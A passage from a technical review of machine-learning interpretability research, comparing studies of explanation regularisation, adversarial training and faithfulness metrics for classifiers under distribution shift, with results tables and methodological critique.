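Adversarial training doesn't always increase reliance on shortcuts. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied a linear classifier with one true feature and one shortcut, each forming two noisy clusters. They varied how often the shortcut agreed with the label and how far apart each feature's clusters were. When agreement was moderate, training with small ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on test data where the shortcut was uninformative. When agreement was very strong, it helped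 only if the true feature's clusters were further apart than the shortcut's. Training with ℓ2 perturbations gave no consistent improvement. Wang and colleagues used only synthetic data because it is hard to measure how far apart features are in real images, so a developer can't yet use their conditions to predict how adversarial training will affect a pneumonia classifier.

Moayeri and colleagues' findings make the clear gradients of robust networks harder to trust. Nourelahi and colleagues found that gradient maps from adversarially trained networks locate objects better, yet Moayeri and colleagues' networks, particularly the ℓ2 ones, relied more on the background. The two studies used different networks, so the maps might have shown the background wherever it mattered. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have computed explanations for adversarially trained networks and tested the same networks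 on a natural shift to check this. Networks like Moayeri and colleagues' would suit such a test because their reliance on backgrounds has already been measured without any explanation method.

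## Experiments that train the explanations and then test robustness

Researchers have also run the experiment in the opposite direction, by training a classifier's explanations and then testing its accuracy on shifted data. The usual method is *explanation regularisation*, which minimises

L_class + λ L_expl

L_class is the ordinary classification loss. L_expl measures how far the classifier's explanation is from a target, usually the words or image regions that people marked as relevant. Only the training data need these marks. λ sets the strength of the L_expl penalty.

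The method became widely known through *Right for the Right Reasons*, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez published in 2017. Their penalty is

L_expl = Σ_d [(1 − m_d) × ∂(Σ_k log p_k)/∂x_d]²

where m_d is 1 if feature d is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and p_k is the probability of class k. Only gradients on irrelevant features add to the loss. Summing the log-probabilities of all the classes keeps the penalty active when the network is confident. In a two-class network, the gradient of the sum is the score gradient times 1 − 2p, which stays near full size as p approaches 0 or 1, whereas the gradient of the ordinary loss shrinks towards zero on correct predictions.

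If someone marks the shortcut s as irrelevant in the two-feature example, the penalty pushes model A (t + 3s) towards 4t, which gives the right answers after the shift. But model C incurs no penalty because its score is flat in s around every training input, so a low penalty does not prove that a classifier ignores the shortcut.

OOD accuracy could rise after such training for several reasons. The classifier may rely more on the marked features, or the marks may help in some way that the explanations don't show. The extra loss may also act as ordinary regularisation. Researchers can check this by training on random marks, which would then help too. To test whether the classifier's reliance on the marked features has changed, they can explain it with a *non-guided* attribution method, one that the penalty did not use.

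### Gains on unfamiliar text

The broadest evidence in favour of explanation regularisation comes from Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*. They fine-tuned BigBird, a language model that accepts long texts, to classify the sentiment of short film reviews (SST) and to judge whether one sentence implies another (e-SNLI). They then ran three kinds of OOD test:

- *Unseen data sets* have the same task but a different source, such as restaurant reviews from Yelp.
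- *Contrast sets* contain real examples that people edited to change their meaning, for example by replacing "big dog" with "small dog". The main score, consistency, is the share of originals for which the model gets both the original and all its edited versions right.
- *Functional tests* use sentences built from templates to check specific abilities, such as handling negation or typos.

Joshi and colleagues tried three kinds of explanation: the gradient multiplied by the input, attention in the last layer, and scores from UNIREX, a learned explainer. They combined each with six measures of the mismatch between the model's word scores and the human marks. The table shows a selection of the results, with accuracy for reviews and F1 for sentence pairs, in percent, averaged over three training runs.

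| Explanation and measure of mismatch | SST (ID) | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI (ID) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient × input, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Gradient × input, ranking only | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
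| UNIREX, absolute error | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |
| UNIREX, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

All six attention variants beat the model without a penalty on all three unseen review sets, but only two of the six gradient variants and none of the UNIREX variants did. The ranking measure, which only requires marked words to score higher than unmarked ones, gave the best result on unseen sentence pairs and one of the worst on unseen reviews. Accuracy on SST was nearly the same for every variant, so a developer with only ID data could not have told the helpful penalties from the harmful ones.

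Results on the contrast sets were similar for sentiment. Consistency rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with the gradient method and absolute error, but fell to 29.3% with UNIREX and cross-entropy. For sentence pairs, the same gradient variant raised accuracy on the edited examples from 43.7% to 52.0%, but consistency barely changed (16.8% to 17.5%). On the functional tests, the gradient variants failed less often than the model without a penalty, attention gave mixed results, and UNIREX failed more often.

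Joshi and colleagues conclude that explanation regularisation can bring large OOD gains, but their statistical evidence is weak. They compared 18 variants on four unseen data sets, with three runs each and one-sided tests at the 5% level, so three or four of the 72 comparisons would probably look significant even if no penalty worked. The baseline's accuracy on Movies also had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs.

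Their further experiments give reasons to doubt that the content of each explanation produced the gain. When they replaced the marks on individual reviews with a general list of sentiment words, accuracy on Movies was 95.8% instead of 95.5%. When they marked a random 5%, 15%, 50% or 100% of the training reviews, accuracy on Movies was 92.4%, 86.2%, 89.8% and 95.5%, though one would expect it to rise steadily if each explanation taught the model something. In a separate experiment with 1,000 training reviews, marking five of them raised consistency from 71.8% to 73.8%, and marking 783 raised it to 73.4%. Five marked reviews are unlikely to teach a model what to rely on, so the first gain is probably noise. The main experiments did not include random marks.

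### What the penalty changes in sentiment classifiers

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) used non-guided attributions to check whether the training changes what a classifier relies on. They also fine-tuned BigBird on SST, but trained each variant 15 times. They tested the variants on four unseen review sets: Movies, Yelp, IMDB, and Amazon reviews of films and television.

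They guided three kinds of explanation. Last-layer attention is *local* because it describes one layer. *Attention rollout*, which combines the attention weights of all layers, and the gradient multiplied by the input are *global*. They also included two non-guided methods, ALTI and DecompX, which track how each word's contribution passes through the layers. They measured plausibility by AUC, which is the chance that a human-marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one, multiplied by 100, so guessing gives 50.

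In *joint* training, Ferreira and colleagues minimised the usual weighted sum of the classification and explanation losses and chose the settings that gave the best classification. In *constrained* training, they minimised the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss close to the lowest value they could reach by training on it alone. The plausibility scores in the table are for familiar SST reviews, and each arrow goes from the score of the classifier without a penalty to the score of the guided one. The fourth column is calculated from the published F1 scores.

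| Training | F1, SST (ID) | F1, Movies | Mean F1, four OOD sets | Plausibility, guided method | Plausibility, DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.4 | 91.0 | 90.1 | – | 58.5 |
| Joint, attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 91.0 | 35.6 → 78.6 | 58.4 |
| Joint, rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 90.9 | 27.9 → 28.7 | 58.6 |
| Joint, gradient × input | 94.1 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 50.7 → 53.8 | 58.0 |
| Constrained, attention | 94.5 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 35.6 → 87.6 | 57.6 |
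| Constrained, rollout | 91.1 | 89.6 | 88.1 | 27.9 → 89.1 | 76.9 |
| Constrained, gradient × input | 91.6 | 75.8 | 82.0 | 50.7 → 81.5 | 61.3 |

Joint training on attention raised F1 on Movies from 91.0 to 93.1 and more than doubled the plausibility of attention. But the plausibility of DecompX stayed at about 58, as did that of most other non-guided methods except ALTI, which rose from 59.0 to 64.5. The plausibility of attention also rose much less on unfamiliar text, from 70.0 to 74.6 on Movies.

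A classifier can satisfy a penalty on last-layer attention without changing which words it uses. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the explanation loss. In the review "a dull film by a great director", for example, the last-layer vector for "dull" already contains information that earlier layers gathered from the other words. The classifier can therefore put all its final attention on "dull" and still base its answer partly on "director". Measurements at each layer support this account, because the attention penalty made the attributions more plausible only at the top layer.

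The rollout penalty is harder to satisfy in this way because rollout includes the earlier layers. Joint training left the penalty mostly unsatisfied, and the plausibility of rollout rose only from 27.9 to 28.7, compared with 89.4 when the explanation loss was the only objective. Yet mean OOD F1 rose by 0.8 points, almost as much as the 0.9 points from guiding attention. Such a similar gain with almost no change in the explanations is hard to reconcile with the idea that more plausible explanations produced the benefit.

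Much of the gain came from avoiding bad training runs. With the attention penalty, the standard deviation of F1 on Movies fell from 4.4 to 2.4, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the penalty may help because fewer runs end in classifiers that generalise poorly. Ordinary regularisation could do the same. The gain is also uncertain. On Movies, it is about 1.6 times its standard error even with 15 runs, and a third of the 6.3 points that Joshi and colleagues found with three runs of a very similar method.

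Constrained training made two of the three sets of classifiers rely more on the marked words. With rollout, plausibility rose to 76.9 for DecompX and also rose for every other attribution method, while OOD F1 fell on all four data sets. With the gradient method, OOD F1 fell much further, though the Movies result varied greatly between runs (a standard deviation of 15 points).

These results show that forcing a classifier to rely on the marked words can harm its performance, but they don't show that this makes it especially fragile under shift. With rollout, F1 fell by 3.3 points on familiar reviews and by an average of 2.0 on unfamiliar ones, so the constraint seems to have made the classifier worse in general. The marks may be part of the reason, since Ferreira and colleagues derived them for SST with a heuristic, and unmarked words can still affect a review's meaning.

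Plausibility also failed to predict which classifiers would do well. Among the trained classifiers, F1 on Movies had no clear correlation with F1 on SST or with DecompX's plausibility on either dataset. The study used one pretrained model and one task, but its result agrees with the *VisFIS* comparison, where explanation scores added no predictive value beyond ID accuracy.

### Better accuracy without better heat maps

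For images, a mask usually takes the place of marked words. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether masks improve both accuracy under shift and heat maps. They compared five ways of using a mask:

- *Masked* training shuffles the pixels outside the mask, so the network can't learn anything from their arrangement.
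- *ActDiff* penalises the difference between the network's internal activations for the shuffled and the original image.
- *Adversarial* training here has nothing to do with attacked images. A second network tries to tell the two sets of activations apart, and the classifier learns to make them indistinguishable.
- *GradMask* penalises gradients outside the mask, using the difference between the two class scores.
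- *RRR* is the penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons*.

The first test used artificial images whose class depended on whether they contained one or two crosses. During training, a box in a corner also indicated the class. When the box then switched corners, the ordinary network's AUC fell to 0, but all five methods prevented this. Networks with better maps also had higher AUC on these images.

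Two tests with X-rays gave a different result. In the first, networks were trained to detect an enlarged heart in images from two sources, NIH and the Spanish collection PadChest. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from NIH, and the test set reversed this. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. In the second test, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. The masks were boxes that doctors had drawn around signs of disease.

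The table gives averages over ten training runs. Overlap is the intersection of the mask and the pixels with the largest gradients, divided by their union.

| Training | Hospital shortcut, AUC | Hospital shortcut, overlap | View shortcut, AUC | View shortcut, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
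| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Masked training gave the highest AUC under the hospital shift, with slightly worse maps than ordinary training. ActDiff raised AUC under the view shift from 0.20 to 0.68, while overlap fell slightly (from 0.05 to 0.02 with integrated gradients). GradMask had the best maps under the view shift, but its AUC was no better than chance, though still above the baseline of 0.20. Without a hospital shortcut, GradMask raised overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, while AUC hardly changed (from 0.93 to 0.94). Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between overlap and AUC across individual runs with a shift on either set of X-rays.

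They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not be confined to a particular part of the image. The direction of the beam changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders, and in Zech and colleagues' study the hospital could be identified from most regions of an X-ray. A network's heat map can therefore fall inside the mask while the network still uses the shortcut there. The overlap scores for pneumonia are also so low that differences between them mean little.

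The masks seem to have worked by removing a shortcut. ActDiff and masked training helped when the shortcut reversed but did harm when there was no shortcut to remove. On pneumonia images without the view shortcut, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.76, ActDiff 0.60 and masked training 0.50. The effect of a general regulariser should not depend so heavily on whether the data contain a shortcut. But masked training and ActDiff don't penalise explanations, and RRR, which does, failed to improve AUC in either test. The information in the mask helped, but an explanation penalty was often a poor way to use it.

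Viviano and colleagues selected hyperparameters and stopping points on validation images that had the reversed correlation. A developer who doesn't know what shift is coming can't do this, and would probably see smaller gains.

### Methods that combine several goals

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combined explanation regularisation with adversarial training. Their method, EGAT, adds three terms to the classification loss:

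- The adversarial term penalises differences between an image and its attacked version, both in the prediction and in the Grad-CAM map.
- The guidance term penalises differences between the Grad-CAM map and a target map.
- The mixing term trains the network on blends of two images from the same class. It requires the map of the blend to match the blend of the maps, and favours small maps.

The default target map is the image in greyscale. Chen and colleagues argue that brightness tends to bring out the outlines of objects. But this gives a white wall higher target values than a black dog in front of it, so the default target is an explanation only in a very loose sense.

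Their OOD tests used VLCS, a benchmark that combines four photograph collections with the same five classes. They trained on each collection in turn and tested on the other three, which gives 12 comparisons. EGAT had the best average rank of the six methods, 2.17, and never ranked below third. SGDrop, which hides the most influential features during training, was second with an average of 2.83.

The ranks are unreliable because the published accuracies of SGDrop and another competitor, DRE, are the same in both directions for three pairs of datasets. For example, DRE scores 34.75% both when trained on Caltech101 and tested on SUN09 and when trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101. This looks like a copying error. The other methods' results don't have this problem. Averaged over the 12 comparisons, accuracy was 61.5% for ordinary training, 63.6% for a plain input-gradient penalty and 65.9%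 for EGAT. The plain penalty produced nearly half of EGAT's gain over ordinary training, even though it has no target map.

Chen and colleagues also varied the target map. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the averages added. The paper's caption names a different training dataset, but the numbers match those for networks trained on Caltech101.

| Training on Caltech101 | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 | Average |
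|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.1 | 34.7 | 48.0 | 36.9 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 33.0 | 43.0 | 53.0 | 43.0 |
| EGAT, greyscale target | 38.2 | 39.0 | 46.6 | 41.3 |
| EGAT, greyscale target with heavy noise | 36.9 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 38.4 |
| EGAT, human-made target | 40.2 | 45.4 | 56.8 | 47.5 |

Only the target changes across the last three rows. Accuracy rises with the quality of the target, and human-made maps add 6.2 points to the greyscale average. This is some evidence that the content of the target matters, but it comes from one training collection, without error bars, and no version used a purely random map. With the default target, EGAT did worse on average here than the plain gradient penalty.

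Chen and colleagues ran EGAT's ablations only on in-distribution data, so the ablations do not identify the cause of its OOD gains. On that data, removing the guidance term left adversarial accuracy about the same or higher in most cases, so the gain in adversarial accuracy comes largely from the adversarial term. They scored the explanations with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but did not check whether an attribution method that the training did not guide showed the same change. Their theory limits how far a prediction can move when only the background changes. However, they define the explanation as the input gradient in the theory and penalise Grad-CAM maps in training, so the theory doesn't establish that EGAT tightens the limit.

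*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses a larger language model instead of people to help produce target explanations for a text classifier. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B a list of possible labels, hid random words from a customer's message and measured how the probability of the right label changed. They combined the resulting word scores with LIME and integrated-gradients scores, then trained RoBERTa to match them. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions in 77 categories, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.5% on unaltered questions and from 70.3% to 85.0% on altered ones.

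GPT-4o altered the questions by adding or swapping in keywords from a similar category. The researchers chose these keywords using the same Llama-based scores that helped train the classifier, so the test favours their method. It also tests keyword attacks rather than a natural shift. A simpler version, whose targets were integrated-gradients scores from an ordinary copy of the classifier, reached 77.9%. Those targets contain no outside knowledge, yet they gave about half the improvement. The main experiments include neither random word scores nor a comparison of guided and non-guided attributions.

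Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train a second network to recognise the suspected shortcut, such as the background, and penalise overlap between its Grad-CAM maps and the classifier's. This requires no target maps. On a difficult set of synthetic dog pictures with changing backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 66.3%, about 11 points above the best competing method. On Waterbirds, the five versions of eX2L scored between 85.1% and 87.5%, compared with 86.0% for GroupDRO, an established method that focuses training on the worst group. eX2L and GroupDRO both drew training images equally from every group, so GroupDRO is a fairer comparison than the ordinary network, which scored 23.7%.

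eX2L also did slightly better than GroupDRO on digits whose colour is the shortcut, with 65.1% to 67.6% against 63.8%. The colour and shape of these digits occupy the same pixels, so separating two heat maps can't separate the shortcut from the true feature. Some of eX2L's benefit must therefore come from something other than making the classifier use the right part of the image.

In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a reward instead of a penalty to train models that write out their reasoning before answering a question about an image. They used reinforcement learning on versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters, rewarding correct answers, the right format and the share of the heat map that fell inside a human-drawn box. Across nine benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model did 1.5% better than one trained without the heat-map reward. When trained with only the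 heat-map reward, it did 0.6% worse than with all three.

Training for correct answers also made the maps more plausible. The share of the heat map inside the box was 19.3% for the original model, 25.3% after training without the heat-map reward and 30.1% after training with it, so more than half of the rise came without any reward for explanations. The benchmarks are general tests and do not isolate a particular shift. Gong and colleagues showed that their maps compare well with others on deletion and insertion, but they used an original Qwen model. Ferreira and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding a map can make it less faithful, so the comparison is worth repeating after training.

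### Regularisation or better reasons

The table shows which controls the main experiments included. (It omits eX2L, which has no fixed target to randomise.)

| Study | Random targets | Non-guided attributions | Test of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | No | No | Unseen text, contrast sets, templates |
| Ferreira and colleagues | No | Yes | Four unseen review sets |
| Viviano and colleagues | No | Yes | Reversed shortcuts in X-rays |
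| EGAT | Noisy, not random | No | Four photograph collections |
| Hybrid attribution priors | No | No | Keyword attacks |
| Saliency-R1 | No | No | General benchmarks |

The best evidence that the content of human explanations matters is still the *VisFIS* control, in which random importance scores removed the gain and left the network less accurate than one trained on answers alone. The results with EGAT's human-made maps also support this, as do those with Viviano and colleagues' masks, which helped only when there was a shortcut to remove. In all of these cases, people supplied information that the training labels lacked about which parts of the input to trust.

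Most of the evidence suggests that the information does not work by changing what the explanations show. Ferreira and colleagues got similar gains whether or not the guided explanations changed, and Viviano and colleagues got their largest gains from methods that do not train explanations. The clearest exception is GradMask under the hospital shift, where AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.74 and the maps improved. Even maps made with occlusion, a method that the penalty did not use, improved (overlap rose from 0.41 to 0.50).

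Ordinary regularisation is enough to explain the small average gains from Ferreira and colleagues' joint training, and it could explain many of the gains Joshi and colleagues report. It probably also explains part of the benefit from EGAT's greyscale maps and from the integrated-gradients targets on Banking77. Explanations can also become more stable without a penalty on them. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, show that the dynamics of standard gradient descent can make attributions harder to manipulate, although this benefit often doesn't extend to attention-based attributions in ordinary transformers. A fair baseline for an explanation penalty therefore needs its training settings tuned as carefully as those of the penalised model.

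Adding random marks to Ferreira and colleagues' design would take little work and settle much of this question for text. If 15 runs with random marks raised F1 on Movies by the same two points, the gain would not depend on which words people marked.

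## Measurements of the same classifier on familiar and shifted data

Comparing several classifiers, or retraining one, always changes more than the explanations. A simpler design is to keep one classifier's weights fixed and score its explanations on both familiar data and data where the classifier is less accurate. If faithfulness falls with accuracy, the score should drop. But the score can drop for at least three reasons, and only one is that the explanations are worse.

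| What goes wrong | Example with a pneumonia classifier | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier changes what it uses | The new hospital has no familiar token, so the network uses the image border. A map of the border is correct. | Edit the token and the border directly in both sets of images, without any explanation method |
| The explainer stops fitting the classifier | The network uses the border, but the map still highlights the token's corner | Refit or replace the explainer and leave the classifier alone |
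| The metric breaks | The network and its maps are as before, but lower confidence changes the score | Score randomly chosen features in the same way on both data sets |

Explainers trained on data are the most likely to become inaccurate when the data shift. An input gradient is computed directly from the classifier for each new image, so it can't become outdated in this way, but it can still be misleading.

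### Scores that rise while accuracy falls

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) expected faithfulness to fall along with accuracy. They fine-tuned BERT on six sets of reviews and tested it on unfamiliar ones without retraining. The later study of REGEX training used the same data sets, 12 transfers, five attribution methods and random control. SST, IMDB and Yelp have two classes, and the three sets of Amazon reviews (digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments) have three.

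Their versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness compare each change in confidence with the change from removing the whole text. Let p be the probability of the class predicted from the full text. Unless removing words raises the confidence, the scores are

normalised sufficiency = (p(top words only) − p(empty)) / (p(full) − p(empty))

normalised comprehensiveness = (p(full) − p(top words removed)) / (p(full) − p(empty))

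Higher is better for both scores. Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged each score over four cut-offs, from the top 2% to the top 50% of words. The table shows three of the six classifiers.

| Trained on, tested on | F1 | Sufficiency, random words | Sufficiency, scaled attention | Comprehensiveness, random words | Comprehensiveness, scaled attention | Comprehensiveness, DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
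| Yelp, same | 96.9 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Yelp, SST | 86.8 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Yelp, IMDB | 88.6 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| IMDB, same | 91.1 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| IMDB, SST | 85.8 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| IMDB, Yelp | 91.0 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Digital music, same | 70.6 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
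| Digital music, instruments | 61.2 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Digital music, pantry | 64.6 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

F1 fell in all 12 transfers, by up to 10.7 points, but comprehensiveness rose in 41 of the 60 combinations of transfer and attribution method. Sufficiency rose in 21 of those combinations and fell in 33.

The random control shows that much of the rise is unrelated to the explanations. When the Yelp classifier was applied to other datasets, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB, but its margin over random words was 0.04 on all three. The sufficiency of scaled attention rose from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on SST, while its margin over random words shrank from 0.09 to 0.04. The raw scores alone would suggest that the explanations had become more faithful.

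A change in confidence alone can produce such a rise. Suppose a classifier gives familiar reviews a probability of 0.95 and an empty text 0.50. Removing the top words lowers the probability by 0.09, so comprehensiveness is 0.09/0.45, or 0.20. On unfamiliar reviews the classifier starts at 0.80, and the same drop of 0.09 gives a comprehensiveness of 0.09/0.30, or 0.30. Text length can also matter, because the top 10% might be two words in a single SST sentence and twenty in a whole IMDB review.

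Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method on unfamiliar data only if it beats random scores, and treating a larger lead as a sign of greater faithfulness. This is much better than using raw scores, but it doesn't correct them completely. If removing random words has half the effect of removing the top words in the example, the lead over random grows from 0.10 to 0.15 even though the explanation hasn't changed. The ratio of the two scores stays at 2, so it is worth reporting as well.

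Scaled attention outperformed random words and every other method on all 18 pairs of data sets. Its lead over random words rose in six of the 12 transfers, fell in five and stayed the same in one, with the same counts for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input never led random words by more than 0.08, even on familiar reviews, so their faithfulness had little room to fall. For these classifiers, faithfulness did not consistently fall when accuracy did.

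A follow-up, *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2022), tested eight attribution methods on six tasks with texts from a different period than the training data. It found no common pattern either, since whether explanations stayed as faithful depended on the method.

Some of the explanations changed because the classifiers relied on different words. Chrysostomou and Aletras show a pantry review that begins "Delicious and at a good price". The classifier trained on pantry reviews relied most on "delicious", whereas the two trained on music products relied on "good" and "would recommend". A classifier trained on few examples of "delicious" has to rely on other words, and a faithful explanation will show those words instead.

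### Models that select words, on new reviews

The same study tested two select-then-predict models, whose predictors see only the selected words. In one of them, *HardKuma*, the selector and predictor learn together. Chrysostomou and Aletras built it from LSTMs, an older type of text network, and compared it with an LSTM that reads the full text. The two models did not differ significantly in nine of the 12 transfers. HardKuma's published F1 scores averaged 2.6 points below the full-text model's on familiar reviews and 2.2 points below on unfamiliar ones, though it scored higher in three transfers. On average, the built-in explanation made the model slightly less accurate but neither more nor less robust.

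*FRESH* takes the top-ranked words from an attribution method and trains a new BERT on them. With scaled attention or DeepLIFT, its score did not differ significantly from that of the full-text BERT in five of the 12 transfers. It failed badly once, scoring 59.3 compared with 86.8 for full text when trained on Yelp and tested on SST with scaled attention. On that transfer, scaled attention had the highest sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the five attribution methods, but FRESH scored lowest with it.

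Chrysostomou and Aletras hoped faithfulness scores would predict which attribution method gives the best FRESH model. They found significant rank correlations in only four of 36 cases and concluded that the scores can't serve as early indicators. Their caution is reasonable, but each correlation uses only five methods, so it must be nearly perfect to be significant.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared the word rankings of two BERTs on the same reviews, one trained on that kind of review and one trained on another kind. The two BERTs' rankings were most similar under integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, which also gave the worst FRESH models. So the explanations that were most stable under a change of training data were the least useful for prediction. They suggest that dissimilar rankings indicate less attachment to spurious correlations. It seems just as likely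 that the stable rankings mostly reflect properties of the words themselves and carry little information about either classifier.

### Right answers with the wrong evidence

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) made the most direct measurement for images in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* They used Terra Incognita, about 11,000 animal photographs from cameras at four fixed locations, and repeatedly trained networks on three locations and tested them on the fourth. They made Grad-CAM maps and scored them by insertion, starting from a blurred image. To make networks comparable, they rescaled the score of the correct class so that it ended at 1.

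With ordinary training, the insertion score fell from 0.778 at familiar locations to 0.584 at new ones. Li and colleagues also trained networks with GroupDRO and *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), two methods designed for OOD accuracy. IRM looks for features that support the same final classifier in every training environment. GroupDRO's score fell from 0.742 to 0.597 and IRM's from 0.612 to 0.520. IRM's score fell the least only because it was already low at familiar locations.

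In some photographs, all three networks named the animal correctly while their maps highlighted tree branches. Li and colleagues call these explanations unreliable, though if a network really used the branches, its map is accurate and the problem is in the classifier. Covering the branches and then the animal would show which the network used, but the study relies on the maps. The difference matters to a developer because a network that identifies an animal from branches may get it wrong at the next location.

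It is hard to tell how much of the fall in the insertion score is due to the explanations, because accuracy at new locations was only about 46% and the score is measured for the correct class even when the network predicted another. Li and colleagues don't separate right from wrong predictions, and they don't include a random control like the one that was so informative for text.

They then tried to fix the maps through training. Their method, *distributionally robust explanations* (DRE), pairs images of the same class from different locations, blends them, and requires the map of the blend to match the blend of the maps:

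loss = L_class + λ D[g(τx + (1 − τ)x′), τg(x) + (1 − τ)g(x′)] + γ(‖g(x)‖₁ + ‖g(x′)‖₁)

Here g is the explanation, D is a distance and τ is a random weight. The last term keeps the maps small because a map that spreads its scores evenly over the image would satisfy the matching rule without being informative. EGAT's mixing term uses a similar idea, but DRE deliberately blends across locations and needs no target map.

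The table gives averages over the held-out locations and over the four held-out collections of the VLCS photograph benchmark. Mixup trains on blended images and labels, and CGC is an earlier method that trains the classifier to give consistent explanations.

| Training | Insertion, Terra Incognita | Accuracy, Terra Incognita | Insertion, VLCS | Accuracy, VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.584 | 46.1% | 0.819 | 77.5% |
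| GroupDRO | 0.597 | 43.2% | 0.766 | 76.7% |
| IRM | 0.520 | 47.6% | 0.760 | 78.5% |
| Mixup | 0.486 | 47.9% | 0.735 | 77.4% |
| CGC | 0.298 | 47.8% | 0.632 | 76.1% |
| DRE | 0.644 | 53.0% | 0.840 | 79.5% |

Li and colleagues say that methods built for out-of-distribution accuracy produce even less robust explanations than ordinary training. This holds for both GroupDRO and IRM on VLCS, but on Terra Incognita GroupDRO does slightly better than ordinary training. Among the five methods other than DRE, networks with higher insertion scores on Terra Incognita tend to be less accurate (rank correlation −0.9).

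DRE ranks first on both measures on both data sets, which suggests that better explanations and better OOD accuracy can occur together. But the accuracy figures for ordinary training, GroupDRO, IRM and Mixup come from an earlier benchmark paper, so each of those rows pairs an insertion score with an accuracy from a different training run. Differences in training could account for part of DRE's 6.9-point gain on Terra Incognita.

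The ablations with VOC2007 held out are useful here because Li and colleagues ran the ablated versions themselves. The full method reached 80.2% accuracy, compared with 78.1% without the penalty on map size and 71.2% without the matching rule, so the matching rule contributes more to accuracy. The version without the matching rule also had the lowest insertion score (0.698, against 0.772 for the full method) but by far the most consistent maps (an inconsistency of 0.364, against 0.773). Shrinking every map brings any two maps closer together, so this consistency score can improve while the explanations and the classifier both get worse.

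DRE training used Grad-CAM, and Li and colleagues checked the result with two methods not used in training, integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP. In the examples they show, the areas highlighted by these methods also moved from the background to the animal. This suggests that the network itself had changed, though they give no scores for this check.

### Explainers that learned from familiar data

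Some explainers for language models are themselves trained networks. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) takes the activations at one layer, a vector h, and describes them with a much longer list of numbers z, almost all of them zero. It then reconstructs the activations as

ĥ = Wz + b

Each entry of z is a *feature*, which researchers try to interpret by looking at the texts that activate it. Each column of W, the dictionary, is one feature's direction in activation space. A *transcoder* has the same form but takes the input of one of the model's processing blocks and reconstructs the block's output. Both learn from activations on familiar text, and unfamiliar text may produce activations in other directions.

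Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, describe the mismatch with the *second moment* of the activations, M = E[hhᵀ], a matrix of average products. Its r leading eigenvectors span the directions with the most activation energy (average squared size). Let Π_ID and Π_OOD be the projections onto those directions for familiar and shifted text, and Π_dec the projection onto the r main directions of the dictionary. The *faithfulness gap* is

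Δ = ‖Π_OOD − Π_dec‖

If the dictionary matches the familiar directions exactly, the change in the second moment limits the gap:

Δ ≤ (2/γ_ID) × ‖M_OOD − M_ID‖

where γ_ID is the difference between the rth and (r + 1)th eigenvalues of M_ID. The gap in turn limits how much more activation energy the dictionary misses than the best r directions would:

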